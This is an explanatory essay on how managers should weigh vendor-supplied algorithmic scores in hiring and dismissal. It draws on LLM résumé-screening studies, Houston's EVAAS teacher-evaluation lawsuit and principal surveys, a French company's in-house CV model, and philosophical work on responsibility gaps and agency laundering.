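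A more serious difficulty is that some newer models are inconsistent, and consistency is largely why formulas beat experts. A language model may respond to the layout of a résumé, which a formula that adds up test results ignores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested models on résumés that differed in presentation but not in the applicant's competence. Models that were better at judging applicants were not necessarily more stable across these changes. Some of the models were small ones from 2024, so the problem may be larger or smaller in today's best systems.

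*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested models on résumés constructed so that the better-qualified candidate was known in advance. Many models could not consistently pick that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose between them. Kuncel and colleagues' results offer little support for a manager who asks a chatbot to rank applicants, because the chatbot judges the file as a whole, which is closer to what their experts did than to what their formulas did.

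### What a manager has to know

A manager can reasonably defer to a score without knowing the model's weights, but they need to know what outcome the score predicts and how well it has predicted that outcome for recent applicants to similar jobs. An accuracy figure alone is not enough, because if only 20 of 200 applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is right 90 per cent of the time. The useful comparison is with the accuracy of the manager's own unaided decisions, which most managers have never measured.

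Managers also need to know which people the score is less accurate for, and whether irrelevant details change it. They need to know what information the model receives, too. Otherwise they may mark an applicant down for a gap in employment that the score already takes into account.

The HR department could collect this information once and share it, so that managers don't each have to investigate the model. If the answers are satisfactory, a manager is right to follow the score in most disagreements, though the applicant may still be owed a reason that the manager cannot give. Without satisfactory answers, the manager has no good reason to think the model is more accurate than their own judgment. The score may still help them decide which files to read first, but they should also read some from the bottom of the list.

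## What does a manager still control when a vendor supplies the score?

A manager who knows that a score is unreliable for career changers can override it each time one applies. To keep the problem from recurring with every vacancy, they may also want the vendor to correct the model or the HR department to move the threshold. Whether they can get either change depends on who set that part of the decision, which was seldom the line manager if the model was bought.

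### The elements of a decision

The table shows who usually controls each element of an HR decision when the employer buys the model. It is a rough generalisation, because contracts differ and large employers can demand more than small ones.

| Element | Who usually fixes it | What the employer can inspect | What the line manager can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good employee | The vendor, or the HR department from the vendor's options | A general description | Nothing |
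| Training data | The vendor | A summary, and any records the employer supplied itself | Nothing directly |
| Inputs | The vendor | The data it sends to the vendor | Wrong or missing facts, if the manager sees them |
| Weights | The vendor, through training | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Threshold | The HR department, or the vendor by default | The value | Usually nothing |
| Later updates | The vendor | A notice, if the contract requires one | Nothing |
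| Final choice | The line manager, on paper | The decisions on file | The choice, within the employer's rules |

The other rows limit what the manager can do with the element in the last row, which seems to be the most important one left to the manager. In the example of the 200 résumés, the line manager could choose freely between two applicants, but only after the model and the threshold had removed the other 198. The manager also cannot add a quality that the vendor left out. If the model predicts how long people will stay, and the job needs someone patient with angry customers, the manager can look for patience only among the applicants predicted to stay.

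An update to the model can change a decision without anyone at the employer noticing. The three best applicants in the example scored 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78. Suppose the threshold is 0.785 and a new version of the model lowers every score by 0.01. Only one applicant now passes instead of two, although the applicants, the job and the threshold have not changed.

Line managers have more influence over the inputs than over any other part of the system. A manager who sees that the system has recorded the wrong qualification can ask for a correction. Managers may also unintentionally influence the next version of the model if the vendor trains it on their past ratings of staff.

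### A French company that built its own models

An employer that builds its own model can decide more of these elements itself. Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, describe this at Digix, their name for a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees. One of them worked there as a project manager in 2016 and 2017 and collected more than 230 internal documents, in what the article calls covert research. The article also draws on interviews with two of the data scientists. The technology was much simpler than today's language models, but outsiders rarely see the debates that shape a model.

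Digix built one model to suggest online courses to employees and another to rank CVs for recruiters. It received more than 100,000 CVs a year, and its data scientists estimated that about two-thirds did not fit the job. The CV model compared the words in a CV with those in the job advertisement, accounted for where they appeared, and gave a score such as "78% match".

The data scientists, HR staff and company lawyers disagreed about the inputs. The data scientists wanted as much data as possible, including gender, because they thought it would help them correct biases already in the data. The lawyers wanted to justify every variable in advance and leave gender out. HR staff sided with the lawyers, and they excluded gender. HR staff also wanted to be able to explain the models to recruiters and employees, so the data scientists chose fairly simple methods. An employer that buys a finished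 model doesn't have this debate, because the vendor has already made these choices.

Recruiters' choices were the standard for judging the CV model. For each job advertisement in the test, the data scientists compared the model's top 20 CVs with the recruiters' top 20 and found an 84 per cent match. One data scientist called the differences "socially acceptable", though he could not fully explain them because the recruiters relied so much on intuition.

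The article does not report how many people applied for each job, so it is hard to judge how impressive this result is. If 100 people apply, two shortlists of 20 drawn at random will share four names on average, and a match of 84 per cent is very good. If 25 apply, the shortlists will share an average of 16 names, or 80 per cent, by chance. Digix received about 10 to 17 CVs per advertised job on average, so the test may have been easy to pass. Even a perfect match would show only that the model reproduced the recruiters' choices, not that those choices were the best candidates.

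At Digix, the recruitment department sent the ranking only to recruiters, who could follow or ignore it. Coron and Porcher describe no role for the line managers who would supervise the new employees. The training department sent its course suggestions to employees without informing their managers, to give employees more freedom. Building the models in-house therefore gave more control to the employer, but apparently not to its line managers.

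An in-house model can still use content from a vendor. The courses that Digix's models suggested came from the catalogue of Skillsoft, an outside supplier of online training. When employees complained that most of the courses were in English, the data scientists blamed the catalogue. They also argued that users should answer for bad recommendations because users made the final decision. Coron and Porcher found that each group usually preferred to pass accountability to someone else. In their view, Digix itself should be accountable because it built the models.

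### How Houston rated its teachers

In Houston, an outside software company, SAS Institute, controlled far more of the score. The Houston Independent School District runs most of the city's public schools, and its principals are the teachers' line managers. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated many teachers with SAS's Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). The fullest account is the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), which a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote after teachers and their union sued the district.

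A teacher's appraisal had three parts: how well they taught, how well they met professional expectations, and how their pupils performed. EVAAS supplied the third part wherever there were enough standardised test results. Pupils' performance made up 50 per cent of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 per cent in 2014–15.

These percentages limited how far a principal could make up for a low EVAAS score. Suppose each part of the appraisal is scored from 1 to 4, and a teacher gets 1 for pupils' performance and 4 from the principal for everything else. The teacher's overall score is 2.5 if pupils' performance counts for half, and 3.1 if it counts for 30 per cent. The scale is invented, but the weights are Houston's. The district could set them without knowing how SAS's model worked.

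Value-added models estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' progress. They use each pupil's earlier test results to predict how much the pupil should improve in a year, so that teachers are not favoured just because their pupils were already doing well. The differences between actual and predicted results are then averaged across the class, and the teacher is rated higher if pupils did better than predicted and lower if they did worse.

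EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS's calculations were more complicated than this, but the last step was simple. It divided the teacher's result by its standard error, which measures how much such an estimate typically varies by chance:

Teacher Gain Index = (pupils' average growth − state average growth) / standard error

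The index put each teacher into one of five bands:

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to less than 2 | Above |
| −1 to less than 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to less than −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

### Two similar teachers in different bands

Pupils across the state might gain 10 points in a year, while one teacher's pupils gain 7.15 points on average and another's gain 6.85. If the standard error is 1.5 for both, the first teacher has an index of −1.9 and is rated "below", while the second has an index of −2.1 and is rated "well below", although their pupils' average gains differ by only 0.3 points. A third teacher with the same standard error, whose pupils gained 8.35 points, would have an index of −1.1 and the same rating as the first, although their pupils' gains differ by 1.2 points, four times as much.

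The difference between −1.9 and −2.1 is also much too small to show who teaches better. If chance affects the two estimates independently, their difference has a standard error of about 1.4 on this scale, seven times the gap. The economist Jesse Rothstein, an expert witness for the teachers, made the same point about scores of −2.01 and −1.99.

The index also does not show how far a teacher is from the average. Suppose two classes both fall 2.4 points short of the state's growth. With a standard error of 2, the index is −1.2, and with a standard error of 1 it is −2.4. More test results normally mean a smaller standard error, so a teacher with many pupils can get a worse rating than a colleague with few for the same shortfall. A rating of "well below" means that the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, so a principal who reads it as "much worse" may be wrong.

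Some low scores would still be due to chance. For *Houston, We Have a Problem*, Clarin Collins (2014) surveyed teachers in a district she calls "Southwest School District", which her title suggests is Houston. She estimates that about 3,300 of its teachers taught subjects and grades that EVAAS could score. If all of them were exactly average and the standard errors were correct, about 75 would still fall below −2 in any one year.

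### What principals knew that the model might not

A principal knows a good deal about a class. Some teachers in Collins's survey attributed low scores to the pupils they taught, particularly gifted pupils and those who had just moved from lessons in Spanish to lessons in English. One said her fifth-grade pupils "don't grow" after this move. Gifted pupils may already be near the top mark on the test, with little room to improve. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center reports Rothstein's finding that, in some grades and subjects, teachers whose pupils had unusually high earlier results were very unlikely to earn high EVAAS scores.

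Teachers' explanations for their own low scores are not strong evidence, but Rothstein's finding suggests that some were right. A principal who knew that a teacher had a gifted class would then have had good reason to give the score less weight.

Principals might also have noticed errors in the inputs. In Collins's survey, 152 of 871 teachers said EVAAS had evaluated them on pupils they were not officially responsible for. One described a pupil who spent a month in her class and then five or six months at a disciplinary school, but still counted towards her score. SAS said its model could account for pupils with several teachers, but neither principals nor teachers could check whether it had done so correctly in a particular case.

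### What SAS kept secret and the district did not check

EVAAS was a statistical model, and it was opaque mainly because its workings were secret. Most principals could not have followed its many layers of calculations, but an expert with the equations, the code and all the test data should have been able to check a score.

SAS treated its source code and the other information behind its method as trade secrets, and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. When the teachers' lawyers asked for this information, the district said it did not have it. Rothstein saw far more of the code than an individual teacher could, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

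The district could have hired somebody to audit the scores without publishing the code, if SAS had agreed. It admitted to the District Court that it had neither verified nor audited the scores, nor paid a contractor to do so. It also accepted that teachers could not calculate their own scores. They received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of their pupils showing the share of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. A teacher could use these to spot a pupil who did not belong on the list, but not to find a mistake in the calculation.

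Even a known mistake would not be corrected promptly. In its answers to teachers' questions, the district said it could not recalculate one teacher's score separately. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district at the district's expense, and this might change everyone else's score. The judge wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility". A principal who reported an error could cost the district money and change the ratings of teachers at other schools.

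### Targets for removing teachers

SAS calculated the scores, but the district decided how to use them. In 2012 it added insufficient pupil growth, "as reflected by value-added data", to the reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a target of retaining no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective, and used an EVAAS score of −2 as the cutoff for that rating. The target would therefore have applied to only one of the two similar teachers in the example.

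The district evaluated principals and other administrators partly on whether it met this goal. This increases the risk of blame, described above, for a principal who overrides a score, because keeping a low-rated teacher makes the goal harder to reach.

The district wanted 85 per cent of teachers rated ineffective to leave, but over three school years only 20.3, 24.4 and then about 25 per cent did. Principals evidently did not remove every teacher with a low score. The figures do not show how often principals resisted the score, or how many of the teachers would have left anyway.

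The district maintained that it dismissed nobody solely because of a low score, but the judge concluded that the record indicated otherwise. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had terminated for low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post before formal dismissal proceedings. The district confirmed that it had sent four teachers letters accepting a recommendation to dismiss them for poor pupil progress or low value-added scores. It also approved severance packages for dozens of others whom it had proposed to let go over performance and pupils' progress. When Courthouse News asked how many teachers the district had fired while it used EVAAS, a spokeswoman told the reporter to file a public-information request.

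### What the court decided

Seven teachers and the Houston Federation of Teachers sued the district in 2014, and two more teachers joined later. They asked the court to stop the district from using EVAAS scores to end teachers' contracts. The district requested summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. A court grants this if the important facts are undisputed and the law favours the party asking.

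The judge allowed one of the four claims to continue, the one about procedural due process. This is the right to a fair procedure before a public authority takes away something that belongs to a person, which can include a job under contract. It requires the reasons for dismissal to be detailed enough for a teacher to show any error in them. The judge held that teachers had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

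The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. Somebody had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them tested again. An appeals court ruled in their favour, even though they had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. The judge in the teachers' case thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a urine test detects a substance and follows an established routine, whereas experts still disagreed about how to measure effective teaching.

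The district replied that the constitution did not entitle teachers to reproduce their scores "down to the last decimal point". But EVAAS scores had two decimal places, and the judge noted that an error of one hundredth could move a teacher into a different band. The district also argued that an officer at a dismissal hearing was free to disregard the score. The judge wrote that this argument "beggars belief" in view of the district's targets.

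The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. In his view, a public employer should drop a policy that relies on secret scores if the secrecy is incompatible with a fair procedure, and the vendor can keep its secrets. A district in this position can therefore no longer defend itself by saying that its vendor will not share the method. Whether the vendor could be liable is a separate legal question.

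The other three claims failed:

- The teachers argued that EVAAS had no rational connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. The law sets a very low standard here, and Rothstein had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on pupils' test results. The judge accepted that governments may use "blunt tools".
- The teachers also called the system unconstitutionally vague. The judge replied that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how EVAAS worked. A rule can be clear even if it is unfair or prone to error.
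- Finally, they complained that the district made principals bring classroom ratings into line with EVAAS scores, and that this violated their right to equal treatment. The judge did not see how this practice classified teachers into groups, as a claim of this kind requires.

The surviving claim was only about whether SAS had calculated a score correctly. The court treated whether the score measured effectiveness as a separate question, and did not find that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. The judge refused to end the case before a trial, without finally deciding whether the district had broken the law.

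Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the two sides settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. The district, which had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district also agreed to set up a panel with teachers' representatives to discuss appraisals.

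The agreement, as the union describes it, protects teachers from dismissal over a score they cannot check. It does not stop a principal from using such a score for other purposes, such as assigning teachers to classes. It would also allow dismissal over a score that measured teaching badly, as long as teachers could check it.

### Did principals change their own ratings?

Principals controlled classroom observations more directly than any other part of the appraisal. Observations also offered a check on EVAAS, because a principal who sees a teacher give good lessons but receives a low score for that teacher has a reason to ask what went wrong. But if principals lower their ratings to match the score, the district gets the same judgement twice and may take the agreement as confirmation.

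The teachers alleged in their lawsuit that officials pressed administrators to "manufacture deficiencies or otherwise find fault" with teachers who had low scores (The Texas Tribune, 2014). One plaintiff, the biology teacher Myla Van Duyn, said that someone had artificially lowered her observation scores to fit her EVAAS score, according to African-American News & Issues' *Seven Houston Teachers, Houston Federation of Teachers File Lawsuit*. Education Week (2014) reports that the district placed some plaintiffs on improvement plans after the results arrived, although the lawsuit described them as highly respected.

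These are one side's accusations, and the district denied having a policy of aligning the ratings. The judge found enough evidence on both sides for a genuine dispute, but he did not have to resolve it because the claim failed for other reasons.

*Houston, We Have a Problem*, Collins's analysis of survey answers from 882 teachers whom EVAAS had scored, provides some independent evidence. About 58 per cent said that their EVAAS and observation scores did not usually match. Of the 340 explanations the teachers gave, Collins counts 41 (12 per cent) as describing principals who changed observation scores to fit EVAAS. She gives the same count for teachers who called the observations subjective, so it is not entirely clear how many made each complaint.

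The changes went in both directions. One teacher said her appraisals were high but her EVAAS scores were low, "so they had to change appraisals". Another said an assistant principal raised her low rating to "exceeds expectations" after her pupils' excellent results came in. She believed the low rating came from personal dislike. If so, the score corrected an unfair judgement that a principal with complete freedom would have left in place.

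Most principals do not seem to have completely aligned their ratings with EVAAS scores, because in 159 of the 340 explanations, teachers said that their observation scores were always higher than their EVAAS scores. But only 14 to 27 per cent of eligible teachers answered the survey, and unhappy teachers may have been more likely to respond. About 69 per cent of the participants belonged to the union, though their answers did not differ significantly from those of other teachers.

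The same survey shows that principals could give little help with the scores. Collins received 277 comments from teachers whose principals had discussed EVAAS results with them. In 31, teachers said the discussion was superficial because the principal did not understand the reports either. Only 13 said their principal could explain what the scores meant or how to improve them. One elementary teacher reported that her principal had repeatedly tried and failed to find someone who could explain the scores to the staff.

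Paufler (2018), in *Declining Morale, Diminishing Autonomy, and Decreasing Value*, invited 273 principals in one district to give their views, and 70 replied. She does not name the district, but its size (almost 300 schools and more than 200,000 pupils) and its use of EVAAS for half of a teacher's evaluation fit Houston.

| What principals reported | Number out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Always or frequently under pressure to give lower observation or evaluation scores than they thought teachers deserved | 28 (40%) |
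| Always or frequently told which teachers to put on an improvement plan | 30 (43%) |
| Told to put a certain percentage of teachers on improvement plans | 27 (39%) |
| Told to recommend a certain percentage for dismissal or non-renewal | 28 (40%) |

Twenty-eight principals reported frequent pressure to lower their scores, 24 felt it occasionally, and 18 never did. Paufler acknowledges that the principals who replied may have been the angriest. But even if nobody else in the district felt frequent pressure, those 28 would make up about 10 per cent of all its principals.

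The survey has other weaknesses. A professional organisation with an indirect connection to the district helped to design the questions, and some of them allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. The question about lower scores did not mention EVAAS. The link between the pressure and EVAAS comes from the written comments, in which one principal said that ratings "must reflect the EVAAS® scores". Some of the pressure may have come from the dismissal targets or from a general belief that principals were too generous. The principals who reported pressure did not necessarily give in to it.

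The surveys make it likely that some principals in the district changed their ratings or felt pressure to, but they cannot show how many did so because of EVAAS. The pressure came from the school district, whose targets gave principals a reason not to dispute a score. It did not come from SAS, although the vendor's secrecy made scores hard to dispute.

### Principals who relied on what they saw

Elsewhere, principals gave value-added scores much less weight. Between 2012 and 2014, another research team interviewed 56 principals and more than 90 central-office staff in six large urban districts, including Houston, and surveyed 764 principals in four of those districts. About 85 per cent of those invited to the survey responded, so its results are much less likely than Paufler's to reflect only the most dissatisfied principals.

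In that survey, 84 per cent of principals considered classroom observations a largely valid measure of a teacher's effectiveness, compared with 56 per cent for pupils' achievement or growth. About 41 per cent looked at observation data at least twice a month when making staffing decisions, and 18 per cent looked at growth measures that often. The second comparison is less informative because value-added scores arrive only once a year.

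Timing was one of the main reasons principals used the scores less. Most received them in late summer or early autumn, but decided in spring whether to renew a teacher's contract. Principals also said they did not really understand how the models calculated the scores. By contrast, they could learn from an observation which part of a lesson had gone badly and discuss that part with the teacher. Not understanding the scores made these principals less inclined to use them, much as it made Ochmann's experts less willing to accept them.

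But the same districts show how an employer can weaken a manager's independent judgement. In half of them, principals knew that their observation ratings should agree with the value-added scores. Some received reports on how closely the two matched, and in some places the match counted towards the principal's own evaluation. One district leader said that principals therefore looked up a teacher's score from the previous year while observing the lesson, and called this a "total invalidation of the observation process".

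A district could have a legitimate reason to compare principals' ratings with the scores. If a principal gives top marks to teachers whose pupils learn very little, somebody should ask why. But the comparison is useful only if the principal rates the lesson before seeing the score and the district treats a mismatch as a reason to check both. Rewarding principals for agreeing with the score removes the information that a second measure was supposed to provide.

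Principals did use value-added scores when their schools' results were at stake. Some moved low-scoring teachers into grades without high-stakes tests, such as the first years of elementary school. This may have improved a school's results without improving anyone's teaching. Principals could do this without dismissing anyone, and the Houston settlement would not have prevented it.

Texas Standard reports that the state-appointed board of Houston's school district has since approved another teacher evaluation system and, a month later, performance pay for principals that depends partly on pupils' test scores. Teachers and administrators complained about unclear guidance and inadequate training. A principal whose pay depends on test scores may feel pressure to judge teachers by them even if the calculation is public and no vendor is involved.

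## Who is morally responsible when a manager follows the score?

A Houston principal who recommended dismissing a teacher for a low score relied on SAS's calculation and worked under the district's targets. If the score was wrong, the teacher could blame the principal, the district or SAS. The one who morally deserves the blame may not be the one who is legally liable, because the law can make an employer pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

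### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding the action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

A manager can decide whether to sign a dismissal, but often has much less control over whether the employee is dismissed. If the manager refuses and a superior signs instead, the employee still loses the job. The manager may also lose a promotion or even their own job for refusing. This makes signing easier to forgive, but the manager still had a choice.

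The knowledge condition is harder to meet. The manager knows who is losing their job and roughly how it will affect them. But without knowing why the employee scored badly, the manager may not know whether the official reason, such as poor performance, is true.

Ignorance is only an excuse if the person could not reasonably have known better. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) judge responsibility by what people could have found out under reasonable conditions, as well as what they actually knew. They also consider a person's role, citing legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. Anticipating danger at sea is part of a captain's job, just as knowing how staff work is part of a line manager's. A line manager therefore has less excuse than an executive for missing an obvious mistake in one of their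 scores.

### A layoff list and one day to sign it

These conditions can vary widely within a single decision, as an invented case shows. A company is cutting 4 of the 40 posts in a department. A year ago, an executive bought a vendor's system that ranks employees by their predicted performance over the next year. The line manager receives the ranking without explanation and has 24 hours to sign dismissal letters for the bottom four. To spare someone, the manager must give a written reason and name another person to dismiss.

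In an eight-hour day, the manager could spend two hours on each of the four, or 12 minutes on each of the 40. Two hours may be enough to find a mistake in one person's record, but 12 minutes is not enough to judge whether these are the right four people. The bottom four are:

- **Leila**, who completed 70 cases in seven months and then took five months of parental leave. The system divided the 70 cases by twelve months, so she seems to complete about six a month instead of ten. The manager knows about her leave and can look up the figures.
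- **Martin**, whose best years are missing because the vendor's latest update cannot read records from before 2024. Nobody at the company can see this, and the manager joined too recently to remember those years.
- **Ruth**, whose data are correct. Her results fell last year, and the system predicted that they would stay low. This was a reasonable prediction, but she would in fact have recovered.
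- **Daniel**, who really is the weakest performer in the department.

The manager signs all four letters. In Leila's case this is overreliance, because the manager could have known that the score was wrong. The manager could not have known this about Martin's or Ruth's score.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with some learning machines, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Normally, people who operate a machine according to its manual are responsible for what happens, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as the manual describes. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

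This arrangement works because the operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

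There is no responsibility gap in Leila's or Martin's case, because the manager could have corrected Leila's figures and the vendor could have found Martin's missing years by comparing the rankings before and after the update. Ruth's case is closer to what Matthias describes, because she would have lost her job by mistake even if everyone had been careful. But the executive should have known that any such prediction would be wrong about some people. Ruth can fairly ask why the company dismissed people based on these predictions, even if nobody is to blame for the mistake about her. A manager who made the same prediction without a model could also have been wrong, so this kind of gap does not depend on machine learning.

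The layoff case also differs from Matthias's examples, in which machines act without human intervention, sometimes where no expert is available. He mentions a system for diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas and points out that nobody would need it if an expert could check every result. In the layoff case, somebody who knows the staff signs every letter. Matthias also argues that society needs learning machines for tasks that simpler methods cannot handle, but employers chose whom to lay off long before they had such models. His argument would be stronger if the ranking system kept learning from new data, because the vendor could not then rely on a single test.

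### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues do not say whether responsibility gaps exist, but they warn that people can use the idea as an excuse. A manufacturer might say it could not foresee an accident because its product's learning process was opaque, which would distract from its decision to sell the product without enough testing.

They call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do this herself but wants to avoid a fight, so she appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her. When colleagues complain, she says that the committee decided. If she had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, this would not be laundering, even if she could predict the result. She would have to account only for delegating the decision.

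Their definition has five conditions, all of which must hold. They argue that Houston's school district met every one.

| Condition | How Rubel and colleagues apply it to Houston |
|---|---|
| Someone is morally responsible for an area of decisions | As their employer, the district was responsible for hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers |
| They give another person, process or organisation a causal role in it | The district used EVAAS scores in these decisions |
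| They attribute morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability | The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress |
| This obscures how far they themselves caused the result | Talk of pupils' progress hid the fact that the district was dismissing teachers over results they were not responsible for |
| They therefore fail to account properly for what happened | The district told teachers they were ineffective, which was probably untrue given the flaws in EVAAS |

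The last two rows are open to question. The teachers knew that the district was dismissing them, and the district had adopted the policy and the targets. The district could not show that an individual score was correct, which is a serious failure to account for a dismissal, but it is less clear that it hid its own role. A score can also be too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone, even if most of the teachers it identifies are ineffective. Rubel and colleagues also write that the court agreed the district had violated the teachers' rights, but the judge had only allowed that claim to go to trial.

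In the layoff case, the executive would be laundering their agency by telling Leila that "the system identified you". The executive chose the system and the deadline, but this answer directs her questions to the software. The manager could use the same excuse to avoid admitting that they never checked her figures. Under the definition, both would be laundering their agency even if neither intended to deceive her. An executive who openly admitted to buying an untested system and using it to choose whom to dismiss would not be laundering their agency, but would still be treating people recklessly.

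The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis cited Loomis's COMPAS score but also gave his own reasons for the sentence. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that independent factors must support any use of such a score. Rubel and colleagues consider this a good example of how to use a score without laundering, though they concede that the judge may have found reasons to fit the score. The manager in the layoff case could easily do the same if he or she spends two hours looking for a reason to dismiss someone.

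### Moral crumple zones

M. C. Elish's 2019 article on moral crumple zones describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes a Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns that this could happen to people who supervise automated decisions. They may be reluctant to intervene, and developers or employers can then make them scapegoats.

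If Martin complains about his dismissal, the company can show him a letter signed by the manager and say that a person reviewed the ranking. The manager would be a scapegoat if blamed for Martin's missing years, but could fairly be blamed for not checking Leila's figures before her dismissal. The company might also blame the manager while the manager blames the system, leaving the employee without a proper answer.

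The manager still did something wrong in Martin's case by signing without comment, which let the company claim that somebody had reviewed his dismissal. The manager could have asked for more time, or written on the letter that they had been unable to check the ranking. This might not have saved Martin's job, but the company could no longer have presented the signature as a real review.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier decision

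Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship hit the rocks, but people still blame him because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier time when the person had control and could foresee the danger. Rubel and colleagues mention it when discussing the captain, and cite John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without adequate warnings, but adds that no safer machine may have been available. The executive in the layoff case doesn't have that excuse, because the company could have chosen whom to lay off without the ranking.

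Tracing is the best argument against a responsibility gap in this case. On Tuesday, nobody at the company could have explained the ranking. But the executive who bought the system had time to ask questions beforehand and could have refused to buy it if the answers were unsatisfactory.

It is hard to say how specifically the executive must have been able to foresee an error to be responsible for it. Requiring only the knowledge that software can go wrong would make the executive responsible for every mistake, while requiring foresight of this particular error in reading old records would make them responsible for almost none. A sensible standard is whether a competent buyer would have asked about that kind of problem. Employees take leave and vendors update software, so the executive should have asked about both.

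The table shows what each person or company could reasonably have done about the three mistaken dismissals.

| | Leila's leave | Martin's missing years | Ruth's wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Correct the figures and object in writing | Tell the company that nobody has checked the ranking | Ask why her results fell |
| Executive | Ask how the system treats leave, and allow more time | Require the vendor to test every update | Find out how often predictions are wrong before using them for layoffs |
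| Vendor | Count only the months she worked | Compare rankings before and after the update | Tell the buyer how often predictions are wrong |

Tracing applies to the manager only if they had earlier opportunities to object. A manager who helped choose the system, or who saw similar mistakes earlier and said nothing, is more responsible than one who has only just learned of the system.

Researchers also disagree about how much blame the vendor deserves. Cheng (2024), in *Three Essays on HRM Algorithms*, contrasts two views. Many AI and robotics researchers hold the owner or user responsible, much as people would hold a gun's owner or user responsible. Some management researchers blame the designers, because employers buy a finished product that they can hardly change. The gun comparison assumes that the product works properly, that its designers have fully informed users, and that users control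 what it does. None of these assumptions is true of the update that lost Martin's best years, so the vendor is mainly to blame for that mistake.

Cheng argues that responsibility depends partly on what the software lets users see and whether its features do what they appear to do. For example, if the vendor had wrongly labelled the ranking "adjusted for leave" on the screen, the manager would have had a much better excuse for not checking Leila's figures.

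But the vendor's blame does not automatically reduce anyone else's. If both the manager and the vendor could have prevented Leila's dismissal, each is responsible for not doing so, just as two people who ignore the same fire alarm are each responsible for ignoring it.

### Does the employer owe people an explanation?

Even when it is clear who is responsible, the employee may not know why they lost their job. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, argue that withholding this information can be a failure of respect. People need it to act on their values, which the paper calls practical agency. With an explanation, Leila could point out the mistake and perhaps keep her job. Even when people cannot change a decision, they have an interest in understanding important parts of their own lives, which the paper calls cognitive agency. A teacher who learns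 that a score was flawed may at least stop believing that they were bad at their job.

Practical agency is the stronger reason to explain a decision when the explanation could change the result. It is weaker in Ruth's case because her data were correct, though she might be able to explain why her results fell. The interest in understanding applies to all four employees, but it could justify too broad a duty. All 198 rejected applicants in the earlier résumé example would probably like to understand the decision too, and few people would say that each is owed as much as someone who loses a job after ten years. The duty must therefore depend partly on what is at stake.

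An employer might also owe an explanation because it has a more basic duty not to dismiss people unfairly. Rubel and colleagues argue that a system wrongs people if they could not reasonably accept it, which depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. Teachers might accept an unreliable score as private feedback but not as grounds for dismissal. The Washington, D.C., school system dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5 per cent the next year.

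An explanation can help people discover that a system is unfair, but it does not make the system fair. In Tennessee, Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. The state's tests did not cover either subject, so their evaluations included the average results of their whole schools. A school average is easy to understand, but it was not a sensible way to judge an art teacher. In 2013–14, those results fell from the best possible rating to the worst, while both teachers' classroom observations remained excellent. Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure.

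Even if the only purpose of an explanation were to prevent unfair dismissals, an independent audit might not replace it, because an auditor may not know what the employee knows. Leila would immediately notice that the system had counted her leave as working time, while an auditor might see only that the number of cases and the division were correct.

Susienka argues that people are owed more than a correct decision. When a decision could change someone's life, she thinks a person who understands what it means for them should make it and take responsibility for it. She bases this on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. Her examples are judges, doctors and citizens, but her argument could plausibly apply to a manager who has worked with someone for years. If it does, a manager who merely passes on the ranking wrongs Daniel too, even though the system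 was right about him.

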